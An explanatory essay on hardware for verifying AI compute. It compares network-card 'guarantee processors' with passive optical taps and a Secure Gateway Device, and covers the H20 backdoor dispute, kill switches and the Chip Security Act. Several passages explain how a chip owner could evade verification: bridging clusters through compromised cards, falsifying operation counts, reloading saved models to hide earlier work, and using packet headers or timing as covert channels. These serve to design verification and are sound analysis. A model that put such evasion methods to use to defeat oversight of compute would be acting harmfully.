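NVIDIA already sells most of what a governance card would need. Its cards can sign statements about their identity and firmware, apply rules that the host cannot alter, and export telemetry without the host's help. A BlueField-4 can do some of this before the host is running, because it can load the host's operating system over the network and put the policy in place first.

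All of this serves the operator, who writes the policy, receives the telemetry and administers the card. NVIDIA's designs protect the operator's control from tenants, compromised hosts and now AI agents, as one would expect in markets where operators buy the cards. A verifier would need its own role, for example with a policy that the operator cannot change or a feed of measurements that the operator cannot edit. Creating that role would probably require new firmware signed by the vendor.

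Until then, a regulator could ask a company to turn on Zero Trust, load an agreed set of rules and hand over the attestation reports. The company could do all three, then change the rules an hour later, and the firmware hashes would still match.

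## The case for turning the network card into a governance device

Petrie and Aarne propose a network card whose rules the operator can't change alone. Their report is the second of three on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned. A guarantee is a claim about how AI chips are used that the hardware checks and signs, for example that a training run stayed below a certain size. The developer would not have to reveal the model or the data.

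The design in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) places a secure processor between each AI chip and the outside world. In their 2025 report, Petrie and Aarne keep that idea but look for a place where engineers outside the chip companies could build it. They conclude that the network card is the most promising one.

### The guarantee processor, the interlock and the enclosure

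The guarantee processor is a small computer that collects measurements from the AI chip, checks them against the agreed rules and signs the result. It needs its own clock, random number generator and keys, and enough memory for months of logs. Petrie and Aarne would also like it to repeat a sample of the GPU's arithmetic to catch false reports. They want it to match one of the 192 processing blocks on an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU for this task, about half a per cent of the chip, though they think less could work.

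Both sides have to trust this processor, so its design should be open source. Inspectors could then compare randomly chosen chips with the published design. Another safeguard is to install three processors from different manufacturers, give them the same instructions and act on the majority result. Changing the rules would require signatures from several parties.

An owner could easily feed false data to a processor that sits off the data path. Petrie and Aarne therefore put a component they call an interlock on the path itself, so that all data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator pass through it. Ideally, the guarantee processor would read a buffer on that path and control the encryption circuits, while ordinary networking hardware did the rest. The interlock treats the accelerator as a black box, so the same design could work with chips from different makers.

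The secure enclosure is meant to stop the owner from opening the hardware unnoticed. It could surround a single chip, a server tray or a whole rack. For checking past use, tampering only has to leave traces that an inspector can find. Guaranteeing that future use follows the rules is harder, because the enclosure would have to permanently disable the accelerator before an intruder could bypass them.

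Larger enclosures are quicker to design but more likely to contain something that needs repair. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 GPUs, which Petrie and Aarne mention, had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones. A sealed rack would probably need spare GPUs, since technicians could not simply open it to replace a broken one.

### Why the network card

The main argument for using the network card is that data exchanged between accelerators in different servers passes through it. A single accelerator in a large training run may appear to be doing only standard matrix multiplication, but the exchange between accelerators reveals much more about the job.

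Data also moves more slowly at the network card than at the GPU's memory. Petrie and Aarne put the bandwidth of NVIDIA's H100 at about 3,000 gigabytes per second to the GPU's memory, 900 over NVLink and 128 over PCIe towards the network. An interlock on the network card would therefore have to handle only about 4% of the memory's data rate.

The card can read the GPU's memory directly as well as inspect traffic. A guarantee processor could use this to compare a developer's description of a job with what the GPU holds. But the reads pass through several other components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might fake them. When they wrote, NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which protects data while the GPU is using it, also blocked such reads by other companies' devices.

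Network cards already have encryption circuits and programmable cores, and a company that did not design the GPU can supply the cards, as Amazon does with Nitro. Petrie and Aarne treat Nitro as a model for making the card a security boundary.

A processor on the GPU would have better access to data and be harder to tamper with than a network card, but outsiders can't add one. Petrie and Aarne estimate that hardware built into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development. The server's management module is much easier to swap, but it is not on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily fake its readings.

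The argument from the card's position is incomplete, because an interlock has to be on the only path in or out, and NVLink traffic bypasses the network card. An interlock on the card can work only if the enclosure contains every GPU that NVLink connects, up to 72 in current racks. Otherwise, the design needs another interlock on NVLink.

### Forming an encrypted cluster

Suppose an owner wants to join servers A, B and C in a cluster, and a fourth server, D, is not supposed to take part. Petrie and Aarne describe a procedure for this, which would run on the guarantee processors in the servers' cards:

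1. The owner declares which cards will send data to which, using each card's unique ID.
2. Each processor picks its own recipients out of this network graph. For A, these are B and C.
3. The processor obtains its recipients' public keys. In one version, it asks an outside governance system, which sends the keys with an approval certificate and can set limits on bandwidth or time. In the other, it looks them up in a local table.
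4. Each processor generates a random session key and loads it into the circuits that encrypt outgoing data.
5. A encrypts its session key with the public keys of B and C and sends it to them. B and C do the same for their own recipients.
6. B and C decrypt A's session key with their private keys. They can also check that A has approval to communicate with them.
7. B and C load A's key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data, and the link is ready.

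The owner could plug D into the same switch, but D has no session key from A, so it couldn't read A's packets. B has no key for D, so anything D sent would fail B's authenticity check.

The exchange also provides evidence of which cards belong to a cluster. Only a card with the right private key can recover a session key, so in the approval version the governance system's records in effect list which cards can communicate, though not whether they did. The local-table version creates no outside record, so a verifier would depend on what the guarantee processors log and sign. It also gives outsiders no chance to refuse a cluster, which some owners would consider an advantage.

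Each card uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI workloads often send the same data to many GPUs. This is efficient, but it weakens authentication. If card A sends data to B and C, both hold A's key, so an attacker who took over C could send B messages that appear to come from A. Petrie and Aarne suggest that A should occasionally sign a hash of its past transmissions with its private key, which C does not have.

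Set-up could become slow in very large clusters. If each of 100,000 cards had to contact every other card directly, the cards would perform about ten billion public-key encryptions in total. A central approval service could reduce that number. Switches that compute on data in transit would also have to join the scheme and hold keys.

### The fixed set, an earlier and simpler idea

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a blunter way to limit clusters, which they called a fixed set. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a pod of AI chips that can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mentions a related proposal to keep communication outside the pod below 1 gigabyte per second.

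O'Gara and colleagues also consider a cap on how many chips may connect, which a regulator could raise or lower. The chips would check each other's cryptographic IDs.

| | Fixed set | Adjustable cap | Encrypted cluster formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may connect | Chips assigned to the pod in advance | Chips with valid IDs, up to a set number | Cards on the declared graph, with outside approval if required |
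| What outsiders get | A slow link | No link | Data they cannot read |
| How membership changes | With difficulty | The regulator authorises a new cap | The owner declares a new graph |

A fixed set is attractive because it needs no approval service and little cryptography. But chips and network equipment fail regularly in large clusters, and O'Gara and colleagues do not settle how an owner could securely replace a broken chip in a pod. With encrypted cluster formation, the owner can declare a new graph that includes the replacement.

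Network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them, so none can measure the size of the whole cluster. This would be a problem for any limit on the card. Encryption also helps here, because if every link requires a key, whoever issues the keys can count the cluster's members.

None of these designs rules out a bridge between clusters. An owner could train copies of a model in several supposedly separate clusters and compromise a few devices to pass averaged gradients between them. These updates keep the copies in sync. O'Gara and colleagues point out that compromising a few devices could be far cheaper than tampering with every one.

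### Counting operations across a cluster

Controlling the links does not show how much computing went into a model. Regulators use the number of arithmetic operations in training as a rough guide to a model's capabilities, but an owner might report one large run as several unrelated small ones. Petrie and Aarne propose that any data a card sends carry a log of all the operations that could have contributed to it.

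The owner first switches each accelerator off and on again to clear its memory, and its card starts a new session with a count of zero. The log has a separate entry for each source. When a card receives data, it adds any new sources to its log and keeps the higher number for sources already there. The table tracks three cards, with small numbers for simplicity.

| Step | Event | Log afterwards | Total |
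|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's GPU performs 2,000 operations | On A: A 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | A sends its result to B, whose GPU performs 1,000 | On B: A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 | B sends its result back to A | On A: A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | A's GPU performs another 500 | On A: A 2,500, B 1,000 | 3,500 |
| 5 | A and B both send results to C, whose GPU performs 400 | On C: A 2,500, B 1,000, C 400 | 3,900 |

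If the cards kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 at step 3 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. At step 5, C receives two different figures for A because B's log is out of date. A card's count never goes down, so the higher figure includes the lower one, which C can ignore. The final total of 3,900 equals the number of operations the three GPUs performed.

Each entry takes 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the count. A million sources would therefore need 28 megabytes, close to the roughly 30 that Petrie and Aarne give. They consider this insignificant compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. It would add about 3% to a one-gigabyte transfer.

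However, NCCL's default chunks for large messages are at most 512 kibibytes, and the full log would be more than 50 times that size. The cards would have to either attach the log to much larger units of data or shorten it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some cards could summarise the counts of whole groups.

A more serious difficulty is that network traffic does not contain the number of operations. Petrie and Aarne assume the card can get this number from the GPU's counters, the code the GPU runs or its power use. An owner who could falsify that input would falsify every log that includes it. The method also misses work whose results never leave the GPU, such as failed attempts at generating training data.

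An owner could also hide earlier work by saving a partly trained model, restarting the cluster and loading the model as if it were ordinary data from outside the cluster. To prevent this, the card would log a hash of incoming data. An auditor would then have to vouch for the data's origin, or the owner would have to prove that it was already several months old.

For example, Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay between runs, an owner would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations. Ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so the total would be 27 months plus the time for the runs, which would still be a severe handicap for a company competing with others.

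### What the encryption would cost

Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's computing power encryption uses. The standard they use, AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, takes roughly 75 operations per byte, 50 for encryption and 25 for authentication. The H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple integer operations per second.

| Traffic to encrypt | Gigabytes per second | Share of an H100's computing power |
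|---|---|---|
| PCIe, towards the network | 128 | About 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 | About 3% |
| GPU memory | 3,000 | About 11% |

The results are correct, although the printed PCIe formula mistakenly repeats the memory figure of 3,000. At 128 gigabytes per second, the card would need 9.6 trillion operations per second, or 0.48% of the H100's capacity.

The percentages are only a rough guide to real hardware. An H100 reaches its top speed in matrix multiplication, which suits AES poorly, so designers would use dedicated circuits like those on existing cards. Petrie and Aarne want a governance card to encrypt 800 or 1,600 gigabits per second, and the higher figure matches the network bandwidth of one Rubin GPU.

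If a card couldn't keep up, it could authenticate a random sample of the data blocks on a secret schedule. If it checked one block in 100, an attacker who altered 100 blocks would escape detection about 37% of the time, and one who altered 500 would escape less than 1% of the time. But the data would travel unencrypted, so the scheme would no longer stop server D from reading it.

### The roadmap

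Petrie and Aarne outline a development programme for an independent group with $10 million to $100 million.

| Project | Estimated effort in person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | 2–4 to assess existing cards, 10–40 to design an open-source processor |
| Verified record of the computation | About 24 |
| Automated checks of that record | 4 for basic rules, 10 or more for sophisticated ones |

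The estimates total 42 to more than 90 person-years, depending on how ambitious the checks are. They exclude the work of combining the parts and installing them in data centres. Petrie and Aarne think deployment could take two to four years if that work went smoothly. Otherwise it would have to wait for chip designers to build the functions into new accelerators.

The record of the computation is the most ambitious part. It would list every operation on every block of data, and with 100,000 accelerators it could grow by a gigabyte per second, too fast for each card to keep a full copy. Encrypted cluster formation doesn't appear to need it. A programme limited to attesting and controlling membership could use just the enclosure and the processor, which would take 14 to 54 person-years.

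The first part of the series, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), recommends using existing technology where possible. Developers could extend open-source security chips such as OpenTitan, or find out whether a firmware update could turn a processor already in the server into a guarantee processor.

### What the proposal depends on

Third parties could modify existing cards only if the vendor signed the firmware update, and auditors would find it hard to confirm what the new firmware does on a proprietary chip. A replacement card avoids these problems, but the data centre's operator has to agree to install it.

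The largest cloud companies would have to replace their own cluster software and network hardware, which Petrie and Aarne expect to be possible but costly. They also acknowledge that using the network card would require closer cooperation than using a management module, because the card is so important to performance. Developers who expect little help would do better to start with something less disruptive, though it would be less secure and less capable.

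The whole scheme also depends on the enclosure, since an owner who can open the hardware unnoticed can extract the keys. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they can't say at what cost per device. A scheme might survive a few such attacks if tampering with thousands of cards remained too slow or too conspicuous, but even a few compromised cards could be enough to bridge clusters.

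Ansari also objects that the single guarantee processor in the general FlexHEG design is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much performance is lost by sending all of a chip's traffic through one. The encryption estimates leave out the delay from reading buffers, comparing logs and holding data back until a check is complete.

### Prototypes so far

In 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that work had begun on a proof of concept that would use off-the-shelf parts and cost under $5,000 per unit. It was not meant to meet all the security requirements. By the time of the 2025 report, there was a FlexHEG prototype that measured power consumption. In April 2026, Ansari still classed FlexHEG as requiring research and development, a category for technically plausible ideas with no working prototype.

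The nearest thing to a governance card is a prototype by Amodo, which used DPUs in 2026 to limit the bandwidth of individual server trays. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, cite its success as evidence that such limits are viable. They also built a software monitor for four GPUs in two servers, but concede that an owner could trivially falsify its reports. Both projects are closer to the fixed set than to FlexHEG, because they restrict or measure traffic volume without trying to verify the computation behind it.

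Other recent designs also work with groups of machines. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes dividing a data centre into pods and slowing the traffic between them to a rate sufficient for running models but not for frontier training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) puts the checks on the link between the whole data centre and the outside world. These designs need far fewer trusted devices than a scheme with a guarantee processor for every accelerator.

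## The case for separate network taps instead of trusted cards

A guarantee processor on a network card is useful only if the owner and the verifier both trust it. Some researchers would rather leave the owner's cards unchanged and install network taps, separate devices that copy the traffic on a link. The owner could then run any firmware on its cards, because the evidence would come from the taps.

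### The argument against shared chips

Baker and colleagues start from the problems with having one chip both run a workload and check it. Makers of fast chips have commercial reasons to put speed before security. The verifier may distrust the companies that designed and made the chip. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself, so removing it could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. Flaws are also common. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and roots of trust. A separate device has a narrower job, so its designers can put security first. A verifier can also add some versions to existing clusters without replacing any GPUs.

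Baker and colleagues direct this criticism at AI chips and the main processors beside them. They list network cards among the places where a verifier could tap traffic, and they count FlexHEG as a kind of tap. Much of the criticism still applies to a fast, proprietary card like BlueField, though it is less relevant to a card that outsiders design purely for governance.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) would also avoid that card, because its design has no processor that both sides must trust. Cankaya explains why most fully in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI. A rival state could tamper with a chip during manufacture in ways that inspectors would probably miss. Researchers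 have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip just by changing the dopants, the impurities that control how its transistors behave. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so it is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

Nuclear arms control is a discouraging precedent for trusted cards. Researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both parties to a treaty could trust. According to Cankaya, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips, and one review found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. Petrie and Aarne propose a majority vote of three processors, which reduces the danger, but both sides would still have to accept the result.

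### A splitter that both sides can inspect

Cankaya and colleagues rely on passive optical splitters instead. Most data centre links longer than a few metres use optical fibre. The simplest splitter is two fibres fused so that some light crosses from one into the other. It might send 90% of the light to the original destination and 10% to an observer. A splitter has no software, processor or power supply. Both sides can examine splitters under a microscope, or remove one without warning and send it to a laboratory.

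If the verifier supplies a device that reads the owner's traffic and reports hashes of it, the owner might worry that the device also leaks model weights. A splitter on the device's output fibre gives the owner the same bits that the verifier receives. The owner has the original traffic, so it can compute the hashes itself and would notice any extra data. The verifier can check the owner's devices in the same way. Each side still needs processors that it trusts, but it doesn't have to trust the other side's.

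A passive tap uses a splitter to copy the light to a receiver. The live traffic passes only through glass, so the tap can't alter or delay it. An active tap receives the signal, converts it into bits and sends it on. It can therefore change the contents or timing of the traffic, but a fault in the tap can cut the link. nacicankaya recommends active taps for north-south links, which carry less traffic and tolerate some delay, and passive taps for the links between GPUs.

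### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues call their design the Secure Gateway Device. It is an active tap for every link between a data centre and the outside world, with splitters that let each side watch the parts it distrusts. In a common layout, it would sit just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic, so it would handle readable data. A packet leaving the data centre would go through these steps:

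1. The device cleans the header, the part of the packet that contains addresses and delivery instructions. Senders can choose some header values freely and could hide a message in them, so the device overwrites those values. It records the originals so that replies reach the right connection.
2. The device holds the packet in a buffer and releases it on a fixed schedule, because the timing of packets can also carry information.
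3. A processor that the verifier trusts computes a hash of the payload, which is the content of the packet. It can cover a whole group of packets with one hash.
4. The hashes, and nothing else, go to the verifier over a separate fibre. On the way, they pass through a second retiming device, which the owner controls. This prevents the hash processor from signalling to the verifier through their timing.
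5. A splitter gives the owner a copy of the hashes. Another lets the hash processor check that the owner's retiming device hasn't changed them.

The verifier never receives the payload. The owner stores it in case the verifier later asks for the data behind a particular hash. The hashes leave out the headers because networks rarely keep them, and the owner couldn't reproduce a hash that included a lost header.

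Cleaning the headers requires random numbers, because an attacker who can guess certain fields may be able to hijack a connection. The device therefore can't fill those fields with zeros or use a fixed formula. But if one side chose the values, it could use them to send hidden messages.

The two sides solve this with a coin-flip protocol. Each side's device picks a number and sends a commitment, which fixes its choice without revealing it. Once both have committed, they reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If the owner picked 1011 and the verifier picked 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because neither knew the other's number when it committed. The devices prepare these values in bulk and use them in a fixed order, so the protocol doesn't delay packets. Both sides can also use splitters to check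 that the right value went into each field.

The buffer causes a delay, but nacicankaya expects it to be negligible compared with the 10 to 100 milliseconds a model typically takes to produce each token (a word or part of a word). The delay would be much more harmful between GPUs, which often have to wait for each other's data during training.

The gateway would record everything that enters or leaves the monitored area, making it hard for an owner to extract the results of undeclared work. It would not measure the traffic between GPUs, show which servers worked together, or directly prevent undeclared work. Cankaya suggests monitoring smaller areas when a cluster runs finished models, perhaps pods of a few hundred accelerators each. For training, the monitored area might have to include the whole cluster, unless the verifier also taps the links inside it.

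### What taps would cost

The main cost estimates come from Cankaya, who publishes on Substack as nacicankaya, so they are not an independent check on the design. Each estimate has to cover a different amount of traffic.

| Location of the taps | What they record | Estimated share of data centre cost |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the outside world | Hashes of all traffic | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Hashes of all traffic | About 0.3–0.5% |
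| Optical links between GPUs | A random sample | About 0.2–1.5%, depending on the level of the network |

The north-south estimate begins with a group of 256 H100 GPUs that only answers users' requests. It produces about 385,000 tokens per second, and each token takes about 250 bytes once the software has packaged it. The group therefore sends about 0.77 gigabits per second. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs has about 780 such groups, which together send about 600 gigabits per second.

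To allow for other traffic, nacicankaya multiplies this figure by 100. The taps would then need about 150 FPGAs (chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture) and 300 transceivers (which convert between light and electrical signals). At $5,000 per FPGA and $450 per transceiver, they would cost $885,000. xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre of this size, cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add just under 0.01% to its cost.

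The factor of 100 is a guess, because nacicankaya had no data on traffic at the edge of real AI data centres. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the taps would cost only about 0.1%. The estimate's larger omissions are physical security and storage. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an owner with 100,000 GPUs would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. That is roughly 25 times the cost of the taps, even though the tap estimate was for a data centre twice the size. However, they made deliberately wasteful assumptions and think better data management could reduce storage by several orders of magnitude.

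The storage-network estimate is less certain than it appears in the table. The main text of nacicankaya's note gives 0.3–0.5%, while an appendix gives 0.6–0.75% before any optical parts are replaced. The components in the appendix cost $35,000 to $60,000 for a group of GPUs worth $12 million, which supports the lower range.

### Why east-west taps are harder

GPUs exchange too much traffic to record in full. In nacicankaya's example, the links from one 256-GPU group to the rest of the cluster can carry 204.8 terabits per second. Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap on a link carrying 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds.

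nacicankaya therefore proposes putting a splitter on every link but recording only a small random sample. An optical switch would connect one fibre at a time to an FPGA, and the owner couldn't predict which. Sampling 0.01% of the traffic would leave about 20 gigabits per second to process. The equipment would cost about $25,000 per group, or 0.2% of the group's price. The verifier would also need labels from the owner that link each sample to a particular job and training step, which a later check could confirm or refute.

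Optical taps also take light from the live link, and fast links have little to spare. A splitter that diverts 10% of the light weakens the live signal by about 0.5 decibels, and imperfections and joints can add another 0.3. In Meta's measurements of its own data centres, received power varies widely between links, so nacicankaya expects even half a decibel of loss to cause noticeably more failures across a large network. In training, a brief interruption on one link can disrupt the whole job.

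Diverting only 5% of the light would take less from the live link but give the observer a weaker signal. A sensitive receiver may be able to read the diverted light directly at 400 gigabits per second, but the light would probably need amplification at 1.6 terabits.

How easily a link can be tapped also depends on the type of fibre. Many short links use multimode fibre, whose wide core allows cheaper lasers. nacicankaya considers passive taps impractical on multimode fibre, partly because no suitable amplifier exists. Using single-mode fibre, which is easier to tap, for the links between GPUs would add about 0.1% to the cost of a data centre if the buyer specified it from the start, while replacing the optics later would add about 1%.

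Optical taps work by splitting light, so they can't be used on copper links. A copper tap would have to receive the electrical signal, correct its distortion, convert it into bits and retransmit it. The switch chip maker could instead build in a function that copies traffic. Another option is to fit the cable with a retimer, a chip that restores a weakened signal, and add an output for the verifier. Today's retimers add about 60 nanoseconds of delay per pass. Both approaches need a vendor's cooperation, and nacicankaya expects at least a year of development before manufacturing could begin.

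Copper carries the NVLink traffic inside a 72-GPU rack, which leaves a serious gap in what taps can capture. NVIDIA plans racks with 576 GPUs, and nacicankaya believes that one of them could pretrain a model at the 2026 frontier. Taps outside such a rack would miss the traffic between its GPUs, and so would a governance card.

Encryption can also make a tap's recordings unreadable. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier can use the recorded traffic only if it is unencrypted or someone supplies the key. Ordinarily the owner could save the keys and provide them later, but some confidential computing systems hide the keys even from the owner. Petrie and Aarne's encrypted clusters would create a similar problem unless the cards could release their keys for an audit.

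The supply of optical switches would limit a worldwide programme. nacicankaya assumes that the world currently has the equivalent of 15 million H100s. At one switch per 256 GPUs, these would need about 58,600 switches, and the industry made around 10,000 in 2023. nacicankaya recommends starting with north-south taps, adding storage taps over the following months and expanding to the links between GPUs over several years.

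### How far the technology has come

Cankaya and colleagues have tested the gateway's functions only in a software simulation, at about 39 megabits per second, which is less than 1/2,500 of the speed of a single 100-gigabit link. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The evidence for the individual parts is stronger. Researchers at Rice University programmed a commercial switch to clean headers and retime packets, and Cankaya and colleagues cite this as evidence that the approach works at 100 gigabits per second. But the Rice researchers assumed a single trusted operator, and Cankaya reports that nobody has yet built the cleaning function directly into an FPGA's circuits.

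Stock exchanges already use taps where people have reasons to conceal their activity. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt exchange, installed 60 Arista devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic. This is good evidence that taps can work reliably on a fast network, but weaker evidence that they would work for an arms-control agreement, because the exchange owns its network and trusts its own equipment.

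Amodo, which built the bandwidth-limiting DPU prototype, is also investigating whether passive splitting works on fast links under realistic conditions. Its findings will affect how soon a verifier could tap the traffic between GPUs, and at what cost.

Even a perfect tap would need physical monitoring of the site, because an owner could otherwise add a cable or radio link that bypasses it. Cankaya and colleagues propose using cameras, sensors or guards to continuously watch the perimeter, the cabling and everyone who enters. This approach requires the parties to secure all or much of a building, whereas FlexHEG would enclose a rack at most. Cankaya and colleagues also acknowledge that some hidden communication could still pass through the gateway, and that in the worst case it could be significant.

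### The case for a card that can block

A passive tap can record evidence of a forbidden training run but can't stop it, and the verifier may not examine the evidence until the run is over. Petrie and Aarne's cards could withhold the keys that a server needs to join the cluster, so the run might never start. This is an advantage for a rule such as a limit on cluster size, where finding a violation after the model has been trained is too late.

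Supporters of taps can answer that detection may be enough. Cankaya assumes that a state would cheat only if it expected to go undetected, so a high enough chance of detection and a high enough penalty would deter it. An owner may also be more willing to let an outsider put a splitter on its fibres than to give an outsider the power to halt its work.

Taps and network cards differ less than this argument implies. The Secure Gateway Device sits on the only path out of the data centre, so it could in principle block traffic, although its designers don't propose this. nacicankaya lists Napatech's SmartNICs among the products that already capture traffic, so a verifier might build its tap around a programmable network card of its own. A scheme could also combine the two, using cards to block forbidden connections and splitters on their cables to show whether the cards blocked them.

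## The case against hardware that outsiders can govern

Critics of governance hardware point out that a card able to block forbidden connections can also block permitted ones for anyone who holds the right keys. An inspectorate might hold the keys at first, but a thief could copy them, a court could order the vendor to use its own keys, or a later government could use the inspectorate's keys for a purpose nobody agreed to. The card would accept a validly signed command in every case. If all cards of one model trusted the same key, someone who stole it could stop many clusters at once.

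Critics also argue that letting outsiders govern the hardware could drive buyers to other vendors. A company about to spend billions on a cluster has good reason to prefer hardware without such a control, even if it is somewhat slower or more expensive, and a company with something to hide has the strongest reason. The control could end up mainly in clusters whose owners would have followed the rules anyway, while the vendor's rivals supplied everyone else.

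Buyers can distrust a card for at least three reasons. They may fear that it reports on its owner, that someone could shut it down remotely, or that the vendor's government could cut off new cards, spare parts or firmware updates. The third risk exists even if the card has no hidden functions. A design that addresses one of these fears may not address the others.

### The H20 dispute

The best-known test of the argument involves a GPU, the H20, a less powerful chip that NVIDIA designed for China to stay within US export rules. The Trump administration effectively banned its sale in 2025, then reversed the ban that summer. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain security risks in the chip and submit supporting documents (Xinhua, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025).

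Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement, which attributes the risks to "vulnerabilities and backdoors" (backdoors are hidden ways into a device that bypass its normal security). The statement refers to US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and cites unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's technologies for tracking and remote shutdown were "already mature". It contains no test result, description of a flaw or example of a chip that had sent data or shut down. A company can have a mature technology without installing it in a product, and the lawmakers' calls suggest that they thought the chips lacked tracking.

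NVIDIA replied the same evening that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody a way to access or control them remotely. It did not support this with an outside audit of the H20. Neither side gave the public much evidence, and NVIDIA's claim was harder to prove because engineers have no accepted way to show that a complex chip contains nothing hidden.

A later account lends some support to the regulator's claim about tracking. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, recalls NVIDIA representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this" about location tracking. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm the account. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the same measures "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster's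 account concerns what NVIDIA could build. It is not evidence that the H20 contains a secret tracker, and it does not address remote shutdown.

### NVIDIA's argument against kill switches

In August 2025, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, responded to both Washington and Beijing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that NVIDIA's GPUs do not and should not have a built-in means of disabling them remotely. Reber argues that good security uses several layers so that no single failure brings down the system, whereas a kill switch creates a single point of failure that the user can't remove. He compares it to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake.

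His historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but kept a copy of the keys for the government. Researchers soon found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the government's access itself made people unwilling to trust it.

In the post, Reber supports software for diagnostics and performance monitoring, as long as customers know about it and consent, so his objection applies much more strongly to gating than to metering. He writes about GPUs and doesn't mention network cards, but a card that could cut a server off from its cluster would stop a training run about as effectively as a switch in the GPU.

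This argument is incomplete because vendors already have power over the cards they sell. NVIDIA signs the firmware for its own cards, so theft of the signing key, or a government order to use it, is a danger even on an ordinary card with no kill switch. A governance card would increase that danger by adding a deliberate blocking function and giving more people authority over it.

### Location checks in law and software

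The Chip Security Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in Congress in May 2025, is the main American attempt to put governance functions into exported chips. Its immediate purpose is to catch smuggling. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* reports that the original bill also left room for later measures, including remote kill switches. A Chinese buyer could reasonably worry that such measures would follow a tracker.

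The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is fairly flexible. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism, which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, according to the definition quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Periodic site inspections would count, but Rehman objects that they need not be a surprise, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrived.

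According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill on 3 December 2026. Congress had not yet passed the package. Two related bills are also to be attached, and one would ban sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains when the plan to combine them emerged in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

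On 30 November 2026, ahead of any legal requirement, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs for US government audits, and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

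The delay works as evidence because signals have a maximum speed. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond. If a chip answers a message from a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore. An owner can make a chip look further away by adding delay, but can make it look closer only by having another device answer in its place. To prevent that, the chip has to sign its answer with a key that the owner can't extract.

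A network card with a signed identity could answer the same kind of message that location software uses. The reply would locate the card, which an owner can move to another server, but wouldn't show which GPUs are exchanging data. Location software is therefore a useful precedent for asking owners to accept monitoring, but a weak one for controlling training traffic.

### Mellanox and Huawei

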